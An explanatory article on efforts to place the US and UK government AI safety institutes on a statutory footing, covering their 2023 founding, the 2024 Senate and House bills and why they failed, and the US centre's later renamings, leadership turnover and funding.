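# Attempts to Give Government AI Safety Institutes a Basis in Statute

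## What a statutory basis is and how the two institutes began without one

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, develops methods for measuring what they can do, and advises the rest of government on the results. The United States and the United Kingdom launched the first two on 1 and 2 November 2023. Neither country's legislature voted on the launch. Both institutes still exist under new names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A statutory basis is an act of the legislature that creates or recognises a body, so that its existence does not rest on an executive decision alone. As of early December 2026, neither institute has one.

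Members of Congress have written several bills to give the American institute a statutory basis, and British ministers have promised one for theirs. Both institutes were set up with little law, and what these efforts could have changed depends on that.

### Two foundings in one week

The British institute grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI. Within months its name changed from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. On 2 November, as an international summit on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park, the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the new institute put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter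 to the chair of a House of Lords committee, the technology secretary used the slightly weaker phrase "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023).

Ministers intended the institute to be permanent, but no statute made it so. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out its remit and established it with the sentence "As of today, the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute". Ministers presented the paper to Parliament, but there was nothing to vote on. They gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its access to unreleased models depended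 on a pledge that leading companies had made to the taskforce, which ministers hoped to extend to the institute. The taskforce had started with £100 million. Ministers promised to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

The first step in Washington was an executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which a later president can withdraw. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce guidelines for developers, benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and procedures for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults) (Federal Register, 2023). The secretary was to act through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal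 laboratory for measurement and standards. Section 4.1 does not mention an institute. Two days after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* that it would set one up inside NIST to support its duties under the order.

News reports often credit the order with creating the institute, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, did in 2024. The difference matters somewhat in practice because if a president cancelled the order, the institute would lose its original reason for existing but would stay open until someone in the executive branch decided to close it. That decision would not need the agreement of a court or a committee of Congress.

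### Five things a statute can fix

An act can establish a body and set its mission, funding, staffing rules and powers over companies. Funding provisions may make the body eligible to be considered for funds or cap the amount. Staffing rules cover how it may hire and what it may pay, which matters a good deal when the people it wants can also work for an AI company. Its powers may let it compel a developer to hand over a model or information about one. Legislators can settle some of these and leave the rest open, so a promise to "put the institute into law" could mean several different acts.

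NIST shows that an agency can have a basis in statute without having the power to compel companies. Congress passed its founding act in 1901 and, according to the source note to the U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021), added a section on AI in January 2021. Under that section, *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, the director may set up testbeds to study how AI systems fail. NIST's existence is therefore secure in law, and its work on AI has a legal mandate too. But NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, and it cannot make an AI developer submit a model for testing. If Congress had written the new institute into NIST's act in 2023 without giving it new powers, a company could still have declined to cooperate.

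The executive order shows the reverse case, a power given to an existing official rather than a new body. Under section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies to report on their plans for training the largest models, how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden could not create this duty on his own authority, so he relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. The institute had no compulsory powers of its own, and neither did its British counterpart.

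### How a bill passes in Congress, and what it buys

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and members introduce thousands. The first hurdle is the committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The bill then needs floor time, a majority vote (in the Senate, often 60 votes out of 100 to end debate), passage of the same text by the other chamber, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A Congress lasts two years. When it ends, every unfinished bill dies and its sponsors have to start again. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so the bills of 2026 have about a month left.

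Floor time in Congress is scarce, so sponsors of small bills look for a large one to attach them to. The section on NIST's AI work became law this way, as part of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2021, which Congress enacted over Donald Trump's veto.

An act of this kind is an authorization, a law that establishes a body or programme and may set a ceiling on its funding. It provides no money. Congress does that through an appropriation, a separate and normally annual law. This two-step arrangement comes from the rules of the House and Senate, not from the Constitution, according to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service. Congress can therefore depart from it in either direction.

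Congress can authorize spending without appropriating the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $1.65 billion for NIST in fiscal 2024, and NIST asked for $1.63 billion. Congress appropriated $1.46 billion, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024), and part of that went to outside projects that individual lawmakers had picked. Smaller programmes can receive a much smaller share of what was authorized. The same act authorized $125 million for National Science Foundation fellowships for entrepreneurs. These had received $10 million when the Federation of American Scientists published *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*, and a new set of education research centres had received nothing.

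Congress can also fund activities without authorizing them. The Congressional Budget Office found that in 2022, $461 billion of appropriations went to activities whose authorizations of funding had expired. The US institute got its first money from Congress with no authorization of its own. The spending package for fiscal 2024 let NIST use up to $10 million of its existing budget to establish the institute. That budget was shrinking, and a congressional staffer warned in FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* that other research at the agency could lose out. In a letter asking senators for more money, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and 23 other organisations traced the $10 million figure to the explanatory statement that accompanied the act, rather than the text of the act itself. The statement for fiscal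 2026 contains the same "up to $10,000,000", as Federal Budget IQ reported.

An authorization would help the institute, though less than one might expect. Under House rules, a member can object to spending that no law has authorized and have it struck from the bill, and an executive order alone does not count as authorization. The institute was probably safe from this because NIST's AI section is broad enough to cover it, but it had no authorization of its own. An act of its own would also give the institute duties that only Congress could repeal. Saturno points out that such duties survive even when the money to perform them does not arrive, so staff could be left with duties but no funding. Naming a sum can also work against a body because the rules treat it as a ceiling. An act that authorized $10 million a year would make $20 million harder to get.

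### How a bill passes at Westminster, and what ministers can do without one

In Britain, a statute usually starts as a proposal in a party's election manifesto. The winning party puts its plans for the coming session into the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of Parliament, and a minister later introduces the bill. The plan for the institute's statute got through the early stages quickly. Labour won the election of July 2024, and on 26 July the new technology secretary told Parliament in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024) that planned legislation on the most powerful models would place the institute "on a statutory footing" with "a permanent remit".

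A session usually lasts about a year, though the first after an election often runs longer. A bill that has not passed both Houses by the end of the session falls, unless the House considering it has agreed to carry it over into the next. A government with a solid majority in the Commons gets most of its bills through. The obstacles come earlier, when departments compete for a place in the programme and ministers decide whether they still want the bill, so a British bill can fail without anyone voting against it. This is nearly the opposite of Congress, where a bill is easy to introduce but hard to pass.

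Ministers can do a great deal on their own authority. The prime minister decides which department does what, and can move work between departments through a machinery of government change, usually without an act of Parliament. Sunak had created DSIT this way in February 2023, nine months before he put the institute inside it. If an act has given a function to a particular minister, moving it may take a formal order, and if an act has created a body, ministers generally need further legislation to abolish it. A unit that no act names has neither protection. The government needed only an announcement to divide the taskforce's work when it became the institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations moved across, while its work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's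 AI capabilities stayed in the department.

### Protection and agility

The argument for a statute is mostly about continuity. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has worked on a bill to codify the US institute (to write into law what the executive has already created), told a House hearing in early 2026 that it would be "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up a new agency. Obernolte called the institute's evaluations of models essential. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should codify the institute but, according to MeriTalk, said it should concentrate on standards. An act might require either kind of work, or it might only establish the institute by name and let whoever runs the department choose.

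The question for each case is therefore whether legal standing protects technical capacity from political reversal. Technical capacity means people who can test a frontier model, the computers to test it on, and access to the model before release. A legislature can forbid a minister to abolish an institute, but it is much less clear that it can stop researchers from leaving or companies from losing interest in a body they have no duty to help.

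A statute can also make an institute slower to set up and to change, as the founding of the two institutes suggests. By February 2024 the British institute had two dozen researchers, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It had also begun pre-release evaluation, which means testing models before their developers release them, less than eight months after the taskforce started work, according to the institute's third progress report. It is hard to imagine a bill, debates in two Houses and a recruitment round fitting into the same period. Having no statute also made it easier for the institute to change later. Ministers had described its three functions as initial ones and expected it to adjust its activities as the field changed. If an act had listed those functions, some of the adjustments would have had to wait for Parliament, unless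 the act was worded broadly.

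## The Senate and House bills of 2024

Congress came closest to giving the US institute a statutory basis in 2024, when one committee in each chamber approved a bill to do so. Neither bill got a vote in its full chamber. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led the House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). Both bills would have kept the institute inside NIST and given it no power to compel companies.

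### The Senate bill, April to July

Cantwell introduced S. 4178 on 18 April 2024, less than six months after the Commerce Department announced the institute. Young, John Hickenlooper (a Colorado Democrat) and Marsha Blackburn (a Tennessee Republican) were the first co-sponsors. Besides the institute, the sponsors wanted testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems) shared with the national laboratories, prize competitions, public datasets and a coalition of allies on technical standards, so senators could support the bill without caring much about AI safety. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, Hickenlooper talked about the institute, while Blackburn talked about Oak Ridge, the national laboratory in Tennessee, and about finding regulations that hold AI back.

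The April draft gave the institute more duties than the version the committee approved. The official print, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), shows the April text struck out with its replacement underneath. Under the April text, the institute would have had its own director, who could hire staff and accept gifts. It was to carry out regular benchmarking and capability evaluations, with red-teaming where the director thought fit. It was also to examine what happens when other developers retrain a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots), and to write voluntary guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm.

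The replacement omits all of that. It gives the institute the job of "supporting" red-teaming, and of assessing AI systems using information that is public or that companies volunteer. It also cuts the institute's mission to a single sentence about helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices.

Most of the hands-on testing left in the bill was in a separate testbed programme, which NIST and the Department of Energy were to run together. They were to give priority to security weaknesses, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and to add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The April version would also have had the institute's director run a voluntary test programme for foundation models, but the replacement gave that work jointly to the head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy. NIST would have had to reimburse the Department of Energy for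 computing time unless it got a waiver, and the bill authorized no money for this.

The Commerce Committee had to reschedule a markup several times, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), before taking up the bill on 31 July. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, led the opposition. MeriTalk reported that he complained the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and people from big technology companies. One of Cruz's amendments would have replaced the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. No other senator supported the amendment.

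Other amendments did pass, and they changed the bill quite a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, a clause-by-clause reading of both bills by a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, traces four of them to their authors:

- Young added a non-profit Foundation for Standards and Metrology, which could raise private donations for NIST's work. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it.
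- Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, barred China from the proposed standards coalitions until the US Trade Representative found that it had met its commitments to the World Trade Organization.
- Cruz required a White House directive against certain ideas in federal AI policy.
- Cruz also required checks on people who work for an agency without being federal employees.

Cruz's directive could have affected the institute's research. Within seven days of enactment, the White House science office would have had to forbid agencies to promote any of 13 listed concepts. Several are general propositions about race and sex, such as the claim that one race is inherently superior to another, while others are specific to AI. Agencies could not have encouraged developers to assess systems for disparate impacts (worse outcomes for one group than for another) or to design systems to prevent them. Bloomberg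 Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) noted that NIST has worked on bias in facial recognition for decades. NIST could probably still have measured differences in error rates, but it might not have been allowed to advise on what to do about them.

The amendment on outside workers matters because NIST relies on them heavily. By Bloomberg Government's count, the agency has 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers. Under Cruz's amendment, every fellow, contractor or consultant working on AI under the act would have had to certify, together with the head of the agency, that they would perform no inherently governmental functions. The agency's inspector general would have audited the arrangement every year, including who was paying these people. This is a reasonable idea, since an institute that tests companies'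 models should know whether those companies are paying its testers. The Future of Life Institute worried that the amendment would deter researchers whom the testbeds needed.

The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. It approved seven other AI bills at the same meeting.

### The House bill in September

Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September, and the House Science Committee marked it up two days later. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, were original co-sponsors. The bill eventually had three Republican and eight Democratic co-sponsors, according to *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, a bill-tracking page from the American Institute of Physics.

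The markup was friendly, and according to Lofgren the committee dealt with nine AI bills and ten amendments in about an hour and a half. The committee made two changes to this bill, both by voice vote, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labour organisations to the groups that the new body would work with. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, added privacy and confidentiality to its areas of focus.

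Stevens offered another amendment, on the bill's authorization of $10 million for one year. Stevens pointed out that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million, and said the American figure was "not cutting it". Lucas replied that $10 million matched what Congress had allowed in fiscal 2024 and was "more than enough" for the moment. NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work that year, Lucas said, and taking the figure out of the bill would amount to a blank cheque. Stevens withdrew the amendment. Lofgren agreed with Stevens that the bill "significantly underfunds" the work, but supported the bill anyway.

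Lofgren also disliked the name of the bill's new body, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The Biden administration was already setting up an AI Safety Institute to do the same job. Lofgren conceded that the change of name might look cosmetic but thought it could cause needless confusion at home and abroad. Nobody at the markup explained the change.

### How the two texts differed

The table compares the Senate bill as reported by Cantwell's committee with the House bill as introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024).

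| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the body | The director of NIST, within 90 days | The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, if Congress provides money; no deadline |
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety; support voluntary standards |
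| Testing | Assess systems from public or volunteered information; support red-teaming | May evaluate and benchmark capabilities over time |
| Expert hires outside the normal process | Raises NIST's limit from 15 to 30, until the end of 2035 | Leaves the limit at 15; extends the authority from 2027 to 2029 |
| Money authorized | None for the institute | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Powers over companies | No new enforcement authority | No new enforcement or regulatory authority; no duty to share data |
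| Companies' information | Confidential material stays with the company and the institute | No agency at any level may use it to regulate the company that supplied it |
| Expiry | None for the institute; testbeds end after seven years | Six years after enactment |

Both bills gave the job to the same official under different titles, because the director of NIST is also the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology. Both also made all standards voluntary.

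The Senate bill would have done more to secure the institute's existence. It would have written the institute into NIST's founding act with a fixed name, a deadline and no expiry date, so a later Secretary of Commerce could not have closed or renamed it without Congress. The House bill made the duty to establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the under secretary would have had no obligation to establish it if Congress provided no money. Even with funding, the section would have lapsed after six years.

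The House bill had the stronger mission, which explicitly covered security and safety and would have required NIST to assess how AI systems could create risks to the economy or national security. The Future of Life Institute preferred this mission to the Senate's, and it wanted whichever body emerged to be able to run tests itself. But the House bill listed evaluations only among the activities that the centre's work "may include", so a director who wanted to concentrate on standards could have legally dropped them. The Senate bill's list of activities was mandatory, but its verbs were so mild ("supporting", "coordinating", "sharing") that a very small programme would have satisfied most of it.

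The House bill also provided for better oversight. It would have required NIST to send its two supervising committees an annual summary of the centre's budget and goals, and to give staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity, which could help researchers under pressure to change a finding. The Senate bill called for annual reports on the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that would advise the institute, as well as a progress report and a later evaluation of the testbeds.

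The staffing figures of 15 and 30 apply to a special authority that lets NIST hire critical technical experts outside the normal process, as CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) described it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison treats them as limits on each body's whole staff and calls even 30 extremely restrictive, but neither bill contains such a limit, and NIST could have hired other people in the usual way. The special authority still matters because the usual way is slow, and the Senate bill would have doubled the number of places. Those places belong to NIST as a whole, however, so the institute would have competed for them with other laboratories. The Future of Life Institute was right that under the House bill the hiring authority would have expired before the centre did.

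The biggest disagreement of principle was over how the government could use information that companies supplied. The House bill barred every federal, state, local and tribal agency from using it to regulate the company that supplied it. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky", because an evaluation might reveal a danger that called for urgent intervention. This is a serious problem with the clause, but neither bill obliged anyone to hand over a model, and a company's lawyers will worry less about volunteering one if regulators cannot use the results against the company. The Senate bill offered a weaker assurance. It exempted confidential material from freedom-of-information requests and allowed only the institute and the company itself to see it. Read literally, this would have stopped the institute from showing the Defense Department any details of an alarming result, and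 the Future of Life Institute wanted an exception for national security.

Neither bill guaranteed funding for the AI safety institute. The House bill authorized a sum for only one year, and Congress still had to appropriate the money, so the "some security" that the Future of Life Institute saw in it was slight. The Senate bill set no sum for the AI safety institute, which left appropriators free to choose any amount, including nothing.

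### Who lobbied for authorization

The technology industry was in favour. On 29 July, two days before the Senate committee voted, more than 45 companies, trade groups and policy organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to the leaders of both committees. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes their argument that without such a body the United States "risks ceding leadership" to other countries working on AI standards.

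The House bill received its own endorsements in September from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Scale AI and others, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). After the markup, the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety legislation, also strongly endorsed the bill in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024).

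A letter with more signatories followed on 21 October, addressed to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, headed the list of more than 60. Anthropic, Google, Lockheed Martin and Intel had joined since July, and safety groups such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed. The signatories named both bills and asked the two chambers to agree on a final text before the end of the year, with the resources to carry it out.

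The signatories wanted an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", but neither bill's section on the institute mentions testing before release. Developers could have continued to offer early access under either bill, but that access would still have depended on agreement.

Companies' reasons for liking these bills are clear from the letters, which focus on certainty, American influence over standards, and helping ordinary businesses trust AI enough to adopt it. A voluntary institute also placed very little burden on the companies. Some may have hoped that it would make binding rules less likely, but neither letter makes that argument. Groups that wanted tougher legislation also supported the bills, which suggests that they did not see the institute as a substitute for it.

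### Who objected, and on what grounds

Cruz objected mainly to the institute's origins. Axios reported that he regarded the bill as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order. At the markup, Cruz attacked the role that the order gave NIST in guiding other agencies and companies, and cited NIST guidance on generative AI that listed misinformation, environmental effects and societal bias among the risks.

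Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump White House who now ran a think tank called the Economic Policy Innovation Center, made a fuller case against the institute shortly after the October letter. In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), Winfree argued that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it. Winfree wrote that the administration had instead diverted $10 million from a fund for modernising government technology, and that the institute seemed to be benefiting from $337 million meant for rural broadband. Winfree also objected to the staff, singling out Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%. Winfree saw the companies' enthusiasm as a sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets to choose its own regulator.

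The complaint about appropriations is wrong, or at least badly overstated. Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) recorded that four senators from both parties asked for $10 million for the institute around the start of 2024. Congress then let NIST spend up to that amount on the institute but did not increase NIST's budget. The institute was not a regulator, and both bills expressly withheld new enforcement powers.

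The worry about capture is harder to dismiss, because an institute that depends on companies for access to their models has a reason not to upset them, and the Senate bill would have added a foundation that could take their donations. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted a stronger institute rather than none, was also concerned about the donations. The complaint that the institute lacked a mandate from Congress is an odd argument against these bills, since they would have supplied one.

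Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House's AI task force, had almost the opposite complaint. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. He blamed Republicans for refusing to back anything that might cost money or look like regulation. His complaint shows how little some Democrats expected from the bills, though it was not opposition to the institute.

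### Why neither bill became law

Both bills ran short of time. The House committee approved its bill only eight weeks before the election, and the bill's record shows no later action. In the Senate, a committee's bill normally goes onto the calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor, after the chair formally reports it. Cantwell did not report S. 4178 until 18 December, four and a half months after the Senate committee's vote. It became Calendar No. 725 and had no written report, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The bill's record does not explain the delay.

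By then there was little chance of a full debate. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes, but only if no senator objects, and Cruz had been open about his objections. The sponsors needed to attach their proposal to a larger bill, and the obvious choice was the annual defence act.

In November, Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would advance, in the defence act or elsewhere, and Lieu told the outlet he saw "a reasonable shot". Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had just added his name to the Senate bill. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, were working on a package of AI measures to attach to must-pass legislation.

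Lawmakers never assembled the package. Negotiators released the final defence text on 7 December with few AI provisions, as Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported. Congress passed it on 18 December, the same day that Cantwell reported S. 4178 and the Congressional Budget Office sent the House committee its cost estimate for H.R. 9497. *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) described the act's AI provisions as the first that the 118th Congress had passed, and probably the only ones. They included pilot programmes at defence agencies but no statutory basis for the institute.

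Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying that there had been an agreement with Johnson to finish AI legislation by the end of the year and that the Republicans abandoned it after the election. This was the account of a party leader about to lose his majority. Schumer also controlled the Senate's floor time until January, and GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists him as a co-sponsor of the bill, so the Democrats were partly responsible for the delay. But Axios separately reported that a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, Cruz among them, kept several AI measures, including this one, out of must-pass legislation.

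A few hold-outs could have this effect because of how members add unrelated measures to the defence act. Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) reports that an earlier package of 93 amendments consisted of items backed by both parties, the relevant committees and the leadership. If negotiators applied the same test in December, they needed the agreement of Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. S. 4178 was left out even though Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that writes the defence act, co-sponsored it. No published account shows Cruz personally vetoing the bill in those talks, but that explanation best fits the record.

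The November election made it easier to hold out against the bill. Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate, Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee, and Trump had promised to cancel the order behind much of the institute's work. A senator with doubts about the bill could wait a few weeks. But Cruz had been making the same objections since July, so the election cannot fully explain the resistance.

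Some commentators put more weight on the word "safety". Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote that many Republicans had come to see the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies, as Bloomberg Government reported. The House sponsors had already left the word out of their centre's name, and Young offered in December to rename the institute. Yet the House bill repeatedly refers to safety, and a Republican-led committee approved it without a recorded objection. The name was probably an irritant that the sponsors were willing to remove. Young also said that nobody had raised a substantive objection to the proposal, which is true only if Cruz's complaints about the institute's origins were not substantive.

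The differences between the two texts probably mattered least. Negotiators would have had to settle the expiry date, the limits on using companies' information and Cruz's directive, which many House Democrats would presumably have resisted. But such bargaining is routine, and no account of the talks attributes their failure to the wording.

Both bills expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025. Young had already promised to reintroduce the Senate bill. In February, after Trump had revoked the executive order, Obernolte told a House hearing that "we're going to try again this year" (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

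## What happened to the US institute without a statute, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty on companies to report their largest training runs. This did not close the institute, which the order had never mentioned. Trump did not at the same time revoke a national security memorandum that Biden had signed in October 2024, so the staff still had a presidential instruction to carry out voluntary tests of frontier models and issue guidance for developers. On 23 January Trump signed a second order, which told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to produce a new plan for AI within 180 days.

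Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. Later that month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. These are recent hires, whom an agency can dismiss far more easily than established staff. The institute was barely a year old, so it had few established staff. For several months it was reasonable to think that the administration would close the institute or let its staff leave without replacing them, either of which it could have done without asking Congress.

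### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In slides for its outside advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) said the centre would stay inside the agency and work with its older AI programmes.

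Lutnick did not need legislation to do this. He would have needed it if the 2024 Senate bill had passed, though he could still have changed most of the institute's work, because the bill required little more than help with voluntary best practices.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026, still carries the centre's mission statement. The statement describes work that the institute's staff would have recognised in 2024. It makes the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. The centre is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It should concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

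Other tasks have no equivalent among the duties in Biden's order. The centre is to compare American models with those of adversaries, and to check the adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence. It is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That is a trade negotiator's job, and an odd one for a laboratory whose results are useful only if people believe they are neutral.

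In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which the January order had called for. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, a secondary source to be treated with some caution, counts 17 tasks for the centre in the plan. The most important were to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to assess Chinese models, including whether they repeat the Chinese government's positions. The plan also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended that instruction at a House hearing on 14 January 2026, saying that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" NIST's work, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026).

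The centre now had a mandate from Trump's White House and no longer had to rely on what was left of Biden's instructions. The new mandate was no more secure than Biden's order had been, because a White House plan is at least as easy to withdraw as an order.

At the same hearing, Obernolte asked Kratsios whether Congress should codify the centre. According to the transcript, Kratsios called it "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" and praised the change from a safety institute to one concerned with standards and innovation, but did not say that Congress should legislate. MeriTalk nevertheless took his answer as a yes.

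### Leadership in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted only a few days. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that is compatible with this and gives a reason. In that account, officials removed Burns after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

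If that was the reason, it is worrying for the centre's technical capacity, because most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at one of the few companies that build them. Conflicts of interest are a real problem, but an administration that rules out people who have worked at a particular company will have few candidates.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned three months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the departure abrupt. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, whom the Senate had confirmed as director of NIST in May, also became acting head of the centre. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They had not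 done so by early November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

A statute could have made this turnover less likely by giving the director a fixed term or requiring Senate confirmation. The 2024 bills would not have helped much. The original Senate draft at least provided for a separate director, but the committee removed that provision.

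On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which promotes his preferred term for AI. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years. NASA's updated explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) notes that the agency has been revising its public material to match.

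The centre's place in government was also becoming less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

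### Money

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart gets. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST did not have to spend all of it.

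At the January hearing, Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who had called the 2024 authorization too small, said that the 2026 budget removed $325 million from NIST and 500 jobs from its laboratories. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reported that other Democrats at the hearing doubted the administration's request would pay for its AI plan.

Congress did not make a cut of that size. NIST's total funding rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), but most of the increase went to one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen. Without those projects, the account that pays for NIST's research came to about $844 million, slightly less than the $857 million of the year before.

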